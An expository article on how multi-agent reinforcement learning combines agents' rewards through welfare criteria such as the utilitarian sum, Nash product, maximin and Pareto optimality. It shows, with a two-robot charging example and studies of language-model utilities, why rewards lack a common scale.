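# Combining the rewards of artificial agents: welfare criteria and the manipulation of reward scales

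## Agents, rewards and four ways to combine them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a warehouse robot or a trading program, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a number, the reward, follows each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. When several agents share an environment, some decisions affect all of them, and the outcome with the highest rewards for one agent may be poor for another. A welfare criterion is a rule for ranking outcomes by the rewards of all the agents. The usual criteria come from welfare economics and bargaining theory, and researchers in multi-agent learning have adopted the formulas largely unchanged.

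### From rewards to utilities

The reward function is the rule that gives an agent a number for what happens at each step. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the environment is at every moment in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, chance determines the next state $s'$, and the agent receives the reward $R(s, a, s')$. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the total of the rewards over time,

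$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because chance has a hand in what happens, the same policy can yield different returns on different runs. What training tries to raise is the average over runs, the expected return.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A corridor has three cells. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns the only reward, which is 1, and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Let $V$ be the expected return from the middle cell for an agent that always tries to step right. With probability 0.8 it gets the reward immediately. With probability 0.2 it stays in the middle cell, and its expected return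 from the next step onward is discounted to $0.9V$. So $V = 0.8 + 0.18V$, which makes $V$ about 0.976. The same method gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell, which is one step further from the reward.

In economics, an agent's utility is a number that represents how much it prefers an outcome. Game theorists often start from the agent's ranking of outcomes and treat the numbers as one way of writing it down. In reinforcement learning the numbers come first, in whatever unit the designer of the reward function chose, and the natural candidate for an agent's utility is its expected return. An outcome is then a joint policy, one policy for each agent, and $u_i$ is the expected return of agent $i$ when all of them follow it. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means that its training pushes it towards policies with a higher expected return, and implies nothing about feelings.

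Whether there is anything to combine depends on how the agents' reward functions relate. If every agent receives the same reward, the best outcome for one is the best for all, and Garrido-Merchán calls this the only setting in which "optimal" is unambiguous. If two agents have opposed rewards, as in chess, every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so there is no joint gain to look for. Most situations are general-sum, meaning they fit neither case, and this is usual when agents have separate owners. Some outcomes are then better for every agent than others, but the agents still disagree about which of the good outcomes to choose.

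### Who needs a combined number

A designer who trains several agents together needs a way to combine their rewards, because a training algorithm needs a quantity to increase. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains all its agents on a single global objective, which is the sum of their expected returns at one setting of a parameter and the sum of the logarithms of those returns at another. A designer can also keep the agents' learning algorithms and change the rewards they learn from. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) adds a planning agent that observes the others and gives them extra rewards and punishments to maximize the sum of the original rewards. If nothing limits these incentives, a crude solution is to give each agent an extra reward equal to the sum of the other agents' rewards. Each agent's total then equals the group's total, so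 the agents' interests no longer conflict. The interesting cases are those in which the incentives use up resources or the planner has to learn which ones work.

The planner may also be a mediator between agents that belong to different people. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) compares selfish, turn-by-turn negotiation with the agreement a central planner would assign to the whole group, computed once to maximise the sum of payoffs and once to maximise their product. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the smallest expected return and the product of the expected returns among the quantities a joint policy might maximise.

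If there is no planner, the agents bargain. Bargaining theory describes their situation by the set of utility pairs that some agreement could bring about and the fallback, or disagreement point, $d = (d_1, d_2)$, which is what each agent gets if they fail to agree. The agents themselves must accept a criterion, and they may not accept the same one. Baumann points out that one agent may regard the largest product of gains as fair while the other insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which compares the agents' gains as proportions of the most each could have gained. Cooperation can then break down even though both sides know every payoff. The outcome with the largest plain sum may also leave one agent below its fallback, in which case that agent does better by walking away.

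These settings also differ in where the utilities come from. A designer can read the reward functions in the code, but a mediator often has to work with the numbers that each agent or its owner supplies, and each owner has a stake in the result.

### The formulas

All of the criteria follow what economists call welfarism. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) describes this as the position that judgements of fairness should use only the agents' utility levels. The criteria therefore treat each outcome as a list of numbers $(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, one per agent. They ignore who worked harder, who asked first and who owns the charger, except where the utilities already reflect these facts.

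The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the largest total:

$$\max \; \sum_i u_i$$

The sum of the agents' rewards does not depend on who gets what. In Endriss's example, an outcome worth 101 to one agent and 0 to the other beats an outcome worth 50 to each, by 101 to 100.

Nash social welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies instead of adding, and it multiplies gains over the fallback:

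$$\max \; \prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

The comparison covers only outcomes that leave no agent below its fallback, because two losses would otherwise multiply into a positive number. Many authors set every $d_i$ to zero and multiply the utilities directly. The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one agent's gain makes up for halving another's. Gains of 4 and 4 have the same sum as gains of 2 and 6, but their products are 16 and 12. If any agent gains nothing, the outcome scores zero, however much the others gain. In practice, programs usually maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which ranks outcomes in the same order. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the negotiation benchmark keeps every payoff slightly above zero in its calculation.

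Maximin looks at one agent only, whichever is worst off in the outcome under consideration:

$$\max \; \min_i u_i$$

Only improvements for the worst-off agent count under this criterion. It is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society.

Pareto optimality is a different sort of thing, because it gives no outcome a score. Outcome $x$ dominates outcome $y$ if

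$$u_i(x) \ge u_i(y) \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ and } u_i(x) > u_i(y) \text{ for at least one.}$$

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available outcome dominates it. A dominated outcome is hard to defend, because some agent could have had more without any other getting less. But many outcomes usually pass this test, which Endriss calls "not very decisive", so choosing a single outcome requires a further criterion.

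Garrido-Merchán recommends checking any concept for several agents by setting the number of agents to one. With one agent, all four rules select the outcome with the highest utility for that agent. They can differ only when there are two or more agents.

The sum, the product and the minimum are also closer relatives than they look. *FairDICE* (2025) uses a family of formulas, α-fairness, that contains all three. Each agent's utility $x$ first goes through the function

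$$f(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad f(x) = \log x \quad (\alpha = 1)$$

and the results are then added up. At $\alpha = 0$ the function changes nothing and the total is the utilitarian sum. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the sum of logarithms, hence Nash social welfare with the fallback at zero. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the lowest utility swamps all the others and the ranking approaches maximin. So a designer can treat the choice of criterion as a dial for how much extra weight goes to agents that have little. Nothing in the mathematics says where to set it. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) recalls the old result from welfare economics that any particular formula for social welfare rests on a value judgement.

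### Two robots and one charging station

Robots A and B work in the same building for different owners and share one charging station. Four schedules are possible. Under S1, A can charge at any time and B gets what is left over. Under S2, they take turns. Under S3, B has priority. If they reach no agreement, the fallback is S4, in which neither robot charges or does any work and both have a utility of 0. The fallback point is therefore $d = (0, 0)$, and each robot's gain over it equals its utility. We assume for now that no one misreports any utilities.

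| Schedule | Utility of A | Utility of B | Sum | Product of gains | Minimum | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| S2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 | yes |
| S3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| S4 (no agreement) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The sum, product and minimum of the rewards are all highest under S2. Pareto optimality rules out only S4, which every other schedule dominates. S1, S2 and S3 all remain because moving from S2 to S1 helps A but hurts B, and moving from S2 to S3 helps B but hurts A.

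All three formulas choose S2 because it has both the largest total and the most even split. For the same reason, no value of $\alpha$ from zero upwards makes another schedule win. The margins differ widely, though. S2 beats S1 by 36 to 10 on the product and by 6 to 1 on the minimum, but only by 12 to 11 on the sum.

The word "expected" also leaves open whether to average over chance outcomes before or after combining the robots' utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between S1 and S3. One robot ends up with 1 either way, so the minimum after the toss is always 1. Before the toss, A's expected utility is 5.5 and B's is 5, so the minimum is 5. The product averages 9.5 if it is calculated after each toss, but is 27.5 if the utilities are averaged first. Only the sum is the same in both cases, at 10.5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging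 first, on the ground that the other order cannot guarantee fair treatment when the welfare formula is not a weighted sum. Taking expected return as the utility also means averaging first. A critic could reply that having had a chance to win the toss does little for the robot that ends up with 1. The order does not affect the choice of schedule here, because S2 gives both robots a higher expected utility than the coin toss.

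Now suppose A multiplies its utilities for the four schedules by ten, so that they become 100, 60, 10 and 0, while B's stay the same. A's preferences have not changed, because it still ranks the schedules in the same order and the same policy still earns it the highest expected return. Which of the rules now choose a different schedule?

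## Why rewards have no natural common scale

After A multiplies its utilities by ten, the utilitarian sum picks S1, with a total of 101 against 66 for S2. Maximin switches to S3, because B now has the lower number under S1, S2 and S3, and S3 is the best of them for B. Nash social welfare stays with S2, and the same three schedules remain Pareto optimal. So two of the four rules give a new answer for the same preferences. A's preferences fit 100, 60, 10 and 0 as well as they fit 10, 6, 1 and 0, so they give no basis for treating the larger numbers as inflated and correcting them.

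### Utilities from gambles

A ranking alone does not show how strong each preference is. If A prefers S1 to S2 and S2 to S4, the utilities 10, 6 and 0 represent that ranking, but so do 10, 9.9 and 0. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained more information from an agent's preferences by including its preferences over gambles.

Take S1, S2 and S4, and begin by giving S4 the number 0 and S1 the number 1. Then offer A a choice between S2 for certain and a gamble that leads to S1 with probability $p$ and to S4 otherwise. If $p$ is close to 1, A takes the gamble, and if $p$ is close to 0, A takes S2. Somewhere in between A is indifferent, and for A this happens at $p = 0.6$. The utility of S2 must then equal the expected utility of the gamble:

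$$u(S2) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

Any further outcome gets its number from the same kind of question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for every agent whose preferences over gambles meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference. And if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it maximised its expected utility.

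The 0 and the 1 at the start were arbitrary, though. Starting from 20 for S4 and 120 for S1 gives S2 a utility of $0.6 \times 120 + 0.4 \times 20 = 80$, and the numbers 120, 80 and 20 predict exactly the same choices as 1, 0.6 and 0. In general, if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does

$$u' = a u + b \quad (a > 0).$$

Replacing $u$ with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, preserves the ranking of gambles, because the expected value of $au + b$ is $a$ times the expected value of $u$, plus $b$. No other kind of change preserves the ranking of all gambles. For example, squaring A's utilities turns 10, 6 and 0 into 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but moves the point of indifference from $p = 0.6$ to $p = 0.36$.

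A's answers about gambles therefore show that S2 lies 60% of the way up from S4 to S1, but not how far apart S4 and S1 are or where zero lies. Temperature scales also have an arbitrary unit and zero, but anyone can put a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer into the same water and work out the conversion. A's answers depend only on A's preferences, and B's scale is built from another arbitrary pair of numbers, so the answers provide no way to convert one scale to the other.

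### The same freedom in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can have this problem too, even though the designer specifies the reward function in exact numbers. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and the designer's choice among them can be arbitrary.

If the reward at the end of the three-cell corridor is 100 instead of 1, the equation for the middle cell becomes $V = 80 + 0.18V$, and $V$ rises from 0.976 to 97.6. The left-hand cell goes from 0.857 to 85.7. The same happens to every policy: its expected return grows a hundredfold, so the best policy remains the best. (Training itself may go differently, since many learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards.)

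The zero point needs more care. Adding a constant to the return of every policy doesn't change which policy is best, but adding one to the reward at every step can, because some policies take more steps than others. Suppose the corridor agent gets an extra 1 for each step. Heading right from the middle cell is now worth $(0.8 + 1)/0.82$, or about 2.2. An agent that never enters the right-hand cell collects 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the best policy is now never to finish. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their choices, treats constant shifts as harmless only if the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled.

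In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of shift that is always safe, potential-based shaping. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The step into a state adds its discounted potential and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over a whole run only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left. Every policy's return from that state therefore falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, provided the potential is zero wherever a run can end. With a potential of 5 for the middle cell and 0 for the others, the expected return from the middle cell drops from 0.976 to −4.024, and heading right is still the best policy.

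This freedom also limits what an observer can learn. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping of this kind, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that an agent's choices depend only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all those values equally leaves the policy unchanged. Researchers get a single answer by adding a normalisation, a convention that picks one of the many reward functions that fit.

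Total reward also depends on step length, horizon and discount factor. A robot that earns 1 per step collects 3,600 in an hour if a step lasts a second, and 60 if it lasts a minute. A longer horizon, meaning more steps that count, also raises the total. If the robot earns 1 per step forever, its return is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. Two owners who both wrote "1 per step" into their code may therefore have robots whose utilities differ tenfold because of the discount factor alone. Changing the discount factor is more than a change of unit, however, because it can change which policy is best.

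The missing scale becomes a practical problem as soon as a designer adds returns together. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, train an agent to take account of others who will use the same environment after it. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its reward gains an extra term, which in simplified form is

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i V_i(s')$$

where $V_i(s')$ is the expected return of agent $i$ from then on and $\alpha_i$ is a "caring coefficient". The coefficients look like a statement of how much the agent should care about each of the others. But $\alpha_i$ and $V_i$ matter only through their product. If someone multiplies agent $i$'s rewards by ten, a coefficient of 0.1 does what a coefficient of 1 did before. Equal coefficients therefore mean equal care only if the rewards already share a scale. A variant for the worst-off agent uses the smallest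 of the products $\alpha_i V_i$ and has the same weakness.

The zero point matters in this method too. If the extra term is negative, the agent may gain by delaying the end of its run. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the best policy is certain to finish if the agent loses some of its own reward at every step and can finish from every state.

### Money, range and wellbeing

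If preferences and reward functions do not supply a common unit, something outside them might, and money is the most practical candidate. Suppose each robot's utility for a schedule is the sum in euros that its owner would pay to have that schedule rather than none. If S2 is worth 4 euros less than S1 to A's owner and 5 euros more to B's owner, B's owner can pay A's owner 4.50 to switch to S2, and both gain. The larger total under S2 then means that the owners could make a trade that benefits them both. Any other resource that both robots can use and exchange, such as battery charge, would also work.

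Measuring rewards in euros is flawed because a euro does not matter equally to everyone. An owner with ten times the budget might offer 100, 60 and 10 euros for the same three schedules, and the sum would favour that owner's robot because the owner is richer. Battery charge has the same defect, since an extra unit makes more difference to a nearly empty robot than to a nearly full one. Many reward functions also do not include any resource that the agents could trade.

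The distance between an agent's worst and best outcomes seems a fairer unit. Setting this range to 1 for everyone gives each agent the same maximum influence, whatever its wealth, and requires only the agent's own utilities. Rescaling by range, like rescaling by variance, is common for this reason. However, the range is a poor measure of how strong a preference is, because it depends on which outcomes are listed. If a fifth schedule is added that would ruin A's battery, with a utility of −90 for A, A's range grows from 10 to 100. The gap between S1 and S3 then shrinks from 0.9 of the range to 0.09, although A's preferences among the original schedules have not changed and nobody would ever pick the new one. Equalizing ranges also treats every agent as having the same amount at stake. A third robot that cared only about the colour of the charging station's light would get as much weight as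 one that needs the station to work.

Wellbeing appeals to people who think the comparison has a factual basis. A broken leg hurts more than a pinprick, even when they happen to different people, and emergency doctors act on such judgements. If agents have feelings, the strength of those feelings might be a common unit that preferences don't reveal. But no instrument measures feelings on a shared scale, and when people rate their pain from 0 to 10, one person's 7 may be another's 5. Robots A and B may have no feelings to measure. Even among people, wellbeing and utility can differ, since a person may prefer an outcome that will not make them any happier.

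### Reading strength from consistency

Machine learning mostly relies on choice noise, the randomness in an agent's choices, to set the scale of rewards, often without comment. People and language models do not always answer the same question the same way. They waver most between options they value almost equally, so the frequency of each answer might show how far apart the options are in value. This method is appealing because it requires only observed behaviour and the same test works for every agent.

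The standard formula follows from a small model of choosing. Suppose that at the moment of choice option $i$ seems worth $u_i + \varepsilon_i$ to the agent, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, and the agent takes whichever option seems better. It picks $i$ over $j$ when

$$\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j.$$

Assume further that the errors are independent and come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve, which gives

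$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. With errors from the normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which behaves much the same; *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) works through the choice probabilities for both. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the utilities gives

$$u_i - u_j = \log \frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)},$$

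a form that *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses to place texts on a scale, for instance by how negative a political advertisement is. Developers of language models use the same formula to learn rewards from people's comparisons of two answers.

An agent that picks the better option 73% of the time has a utility gap of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. At 95% the gap is about 2.9, and at 99% about 4.6. If an agent always picks the better option, no finite gap fits best, because the fit keeps improving as the utilities move apart. The model therefore assigns stronger preferences to more consistent agents. But a purchasing program may always pick the cheaper of two identical screws to save one cent, while a confused patient may pick the worse of two treatments one time in four, even though the difference matters enormously to them.

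The formula hides an assumption about the size of the errors. Written out in full, with $\sigma$ for that size, it is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)/\sigma}}.$$

Doubling all the utilities and $\sigma$ together has no observable effect. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) therefore fixes $\sigma$ in advance instead of estimating it.

Recent work on learning rewards from behaviour repeatedly finds that choices alone do not determine the scale of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that behaviour identifies the reward divided by the noise scale, and that choices alone cannot identify an unknown noise scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds that, for agents that compete with one another, multiplying their rewards and their noise by the same positive $k$ explains the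 observed play equally well. A researcher who assumes the wrong noise level therefore recovers rewards of the wrong size. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies choices under risk and applies its method to language models, proves that multiplying utilities by $a$ and dividing the agent's sensitivity to them by $a$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. It fixes the scale by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which is again normalisation by the range.

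*UtilityBench* (2026) chooses its unit explicitly. It uses comparisons to estimate how bad a wrong answer is on each question of a test, and notes that the comparisons determine only relative differences. It then sets the penalty for a wrong answer on the median question at 2, twice the value of a correct answer. The fitted model determines the other penalties, which range from about 0.07 to 105. A different value for the median would have scaled all of them up or down.

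Suppose a planner estimates both robots' utilities from their choices, puts S4 at 0 and assumes $\sigma = 1$ for each. If B's faulty sensors make its choices twice as noisy as assumed, the planner recovers half of B's true utilities: 0.5, 3 and 4.5 for S1, S2 and S3. S1 then has a higher total than S2, 10.5 to 9. B loses its turn at the charger because its choices are noisier than the planner assumed, even though neither robot misreported or inflated its utilities.

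Equal noise is a more reasonable assumption for two copies of the same program in similar conditions than for agents with different designs and owners, where it is a guess. If one copy chooses more consistently than the other, the difference more plausibly reflects a difference in what is at stake.

Response times offer a second clue, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of preference strength when training reward models, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding them to the choices clearly improves learning on image-preference benchmarks. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) develops general methods for combining choices with response times. The drift-diffusion model, which is common in this field, describes a decision as evidence building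 up until it reaches a threshold. Multiplying the speed of the build-up, its noise and the threshold by the same number leaves both the choices and the times unchanged. A fast answer can therefore show that the gap between two options is large relative to that person's own noise and threshold, but comparing two people still requires assuming that these are the same for both. A computer program's response time may depend mainly on its hardware.

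### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure AI systems' preferences in this way, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B", and answered every selected question twenty times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. The researchers took the share of answers for an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

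To turn these shares into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and its own amount of noise $\sigma(x)$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, not one of the potentials above. A program adjusts the 1,000 values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ until the formula matches the observed shares as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

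The fit does not determine the scale of the utilities, because multiplying every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. The paper gives no rule for choosing the scale and says only that the utilities lie between about −3 and 3. Utilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would mostly fall in this range. If the utilities were standardized this way, every model has the same spread of utilities, whether its preferences are strong or weak.

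The two versions of the paper also differ on which changes to a utility function preserve the preferences it represents. In the first, utility is unique up to positive affine transformations, $au + b$ with $a > 0$. In the later version, published at NeurIPS, it is unique up to monotonic transformations, meaning any change that keeps the order. The later wording is correct for choices between outcomes that are known for sure, while the stronger affine claim requires preferences over gambles.

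Mazeika and colleagues call the fitted numbers "not perfectly comparable" between models because each model may assume a different starting point. For example, the news that cancer has a cure may have a low fitted value for a model that already treats this as true. They report that these differences cause little distortion in practice. Even if the models shared a starting point, the scale of their numbers would still be undetermined.

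Several of the paper's results do not depend on a common scale. To test whether larger models have more similar preferences, the paper uses cosine similarity, which stays the same if one model's utilities are multiplied by a positive number (though it can change if a constant is added). A second measure, the standard deviation of the utilities across models of similar ability, does require a common scale. The paper also reports that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, hardly affects the fitted utilities, with correlations above 0.99. But these correlations cannot show whether the scale changed, because they would still be 1 if a higher temperature had halved every utility.

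Choice shares are an uncertain guide to the strength of a preference. GPT-4o favoured one of the two outcomes by 90.3% on average, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The random model favoured one by 58.7%, a gap of about 0.35, because twenty coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. Some of the inconsistency is also systematic. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders, which averages to a 50% share for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as the model's way of expressing indifference, and find that averaging over both orders improves the fit. They may well be right, but part of what the formula treats as noise is then a fixed habit of answering.

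Later studies have kept the method and added their own conventions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities separately for each model and subject area, then shifts them so that their mean is zero. It confirms that saving more members of the same group almost always gets a higher utility, but this only tests the order of outcomes within one model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assumes the same amount of noise for every item and uses the fitted utilities to calculate how far the choice probabilities are from 50% on average. It calls the result "decisiveness", which describes what such data measure better than "strength of preference" does, because a model that ranks the items and always returns the higher one should get the top score of 1 even if the choice matters very little.

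Comparisons of strength are better justified within a single model. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how many units of one good have the same utility for a model as a given quantity of another, and conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This estimate does not depend on the unit of utility, since $a$ and $b$ cancel when both sides of the trade belong to the same utility function. They do not cancel between two models, and the models' choices do not determine an exchange rate between a unit of one's utility and a unit of the other's.

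## Pareto optimality, and what the other criteria must compare

The set of Pareto-optimal schedules did not change when A rescaled its utilities tenfold, because Pareto optimality never compares one robot's utilities with the other's. Each robot can therefore use any units. B could even square its utilities, which would change its preferences over gambles, and S1, S2 and S3 would still be the Pareto-optimal schedules, because the squared values 1, 36, 81 and 0 are in the same order as 1, 6, 9 and 0.

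With two robots, Pareto optimality rules out only one of the four schedules, and adding a third agent can leave it ruling out none. Suppose a third robot, C, belongs to a competitor of A's owner and ranks the schedules in the reverse of A's order: S4, S3, S2, S1. C likes S4 best, so no schedule dominates S4, and all four schedules are Pareto optimal, including the one in which A and B do no work. Every outcome is Pareto optimal whenever one agent has no ties in its ranking and another agent reverses that ranking. Any change that helps one of them hurts the other, so no outcome can dominate another, even if a thousand other agents all prefer S2.

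Pareto optimality also admits outcomes that hardly anyone would defend. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two stable outcomes, which give the two players (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto optimal, because each is better for one of the players. But no impartial criterion, meaning one that ignores which player gets which number, would select (1, 11), because swapping the players' rewards gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10).

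But the swap already compares the two players' utilities, since it sets one player's 11 against the other's 15. Dividing the first player's utilities by 15 changes the outcomes to (1, 10) and (0.07, 11). Swapping the second pair then gives (11, 0.07), which (1, 10) does not dominate, and the lopsided outcome now has the higher utilitarian sum, 11.07 against 11. So even impartiality, about the weakest condition one could add to Pareto optimality, requires a common scale.

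### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found that Pareto requirements go much further if the group itself has consistent preferences over gambles. The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give a modern version with a proof. Each agent's preferences over gambles must satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and so must the group's. The group must also respect Pareto indifference: if every agent is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. The group's utility $W$ then has the form

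$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + c$$

where the $w_i$ are fixed weights and $c$ is a constant. These premises alone allow zero or negative weights. All the weights are positive if the group also obeys the strong Pareto principle, which ranks $x$ above $y$ when $x$ is better for some agent and worse for none, and if for each agent there are two gambles that only that agent has a preference between.

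Two gambles over the charging schedules show where the formula comes from. One leads to S1 with probability 8/17 and to S3 with probability 9/17, which gives each robot an expected utility of 89/17, or about 5.24. The other leads to S2 with probability 89/102 and otherwise to S4, and it gives each robot exactly the same 5.24. Both robots are indifferent between the two gambles, so the group must be indifferent as well. With $W(S4)$ set to 0, this means

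$$\tfrac{89}{102}\,W(S2) = \tfrac{8}{17}\,W(S1) + \tfrac{9}{17}\,W(S3).$$

Once the group has set the values of S1 and S3, the value of S2 is fixed. If the group gives S1 a value of 11 and S3 a value of 10, it must give S2 a value of 12, and these values are the plain sums of the robots' utilities. If it gives S1 a value of 21 and S3 a value of 11, it must give S2 a value of 18, and these values are sums in which A's utility counts double.

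The general proof works the same way. Pareto indifference makes the group's utility depend only on the agents' expected utilities. Because the group maximises expected utility, its utility for a mixture of two gambles is the average of its utilities for the two, weighted by their probabilities. A function of the agents' expected utilities that always averages in this way is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

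The premises do not fix the weights. With equal weights, the group picks S2. With weights of 2 for A and 1 for B, it picks S1, which scores 21 against 18 for S2 and 11 for S3. With weights of 1 and 2, it picks S3, which scores 19 against 18 for S2 and 12 for S1. The group satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions in all three cases. Like the caring coefficients of the previous section, a weight matters only in combination with the scale of the utilities it multiplies, so choosing the weights and choosing the scales are the same decision. D'Aspremont and Gevers repeat the economist Amartya Sen's warning against reading the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. The weights may change whenever the agents' utilities change, so the group could count A double today and B double after a software update.

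The controversial premise is that the group should maximise expected utility. Neither Nash social welfare nor maximin does this when applied to expected utilities. The Nash product ranks the coin toss between S1 and S3 above both schedules, but an expected-utility maximiser never values a gamble above all of its possible outcomes. Anyone who prefers the toss to both schedules must therefore reject the premise.

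Peter Diamond, another economist, argued in 1967 that many people's moral judgements do conflict with it. In a version of his example that d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss, a planner has something worth one unit of utility to either of two identical twins. The planner can give it to one twin for certain or toss a coin for it. A third option gives both twins a unit on heads and neither anything on tails. The expected total is 1 in every case, so a group that weights the twins equally must be indifferent between the options. Many people nonetheless prefer the toss to the certain gift, because it gives both twins a chance, and prefer the third option to the toss, because the twins end up equal. Harsanyi's defenders have a good reply about the toss, which is that a group that prefers tossing to either result would want to toss again as soon as it saw how the coin had landed.

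### What each level of comparison allows

Sen introduced another approach in 1970 that does not need gambles. It starts by deciding which information in the utility numbers is meaningful, and requires the planner's rule to ignore the rest. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what follows for the best-known criteria, and Kevin Roberts extended the theory in 1980. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) restates the results for engineers who design energy grids, irrigation systems and traffic control, using costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

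The rule takes any possible list of utilities for at least three outcomes and returns a complete and transitive ranking of them. It must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' utilities for those two. It must also satisfy either the strong Pareto principle or the weak one, which requires ranking $x$ above $y$ only when every agent is better off under $x$. A further condition, anonymity, requires the ranking to stay the same when agents exchange their utility functions. The level of comparability determines which changes to the utilities must leave the ranking unchanged.

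| Level | Changes that must not matter | What the planner can compare across agents | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal levels | $\phi(u_i)$, with one increasing function $\phi$ for all agents | who is worse off | maximin or its refinement, leximin |
| Separate scales | $a_i u_i + b_i$, with $a_i > 0$ | nothing | dictatorship |
| Common unit | $a u_i + b_i$, with $a > 0$ | gains and losses | the utilitarian sum |
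| Common unit and zero | $a u_i + b$, with $a > 0$ | who is worse off, and gains and losses | many rules, including the sum and maximin |

The last column depends on extra conditions, which differ from row to row.

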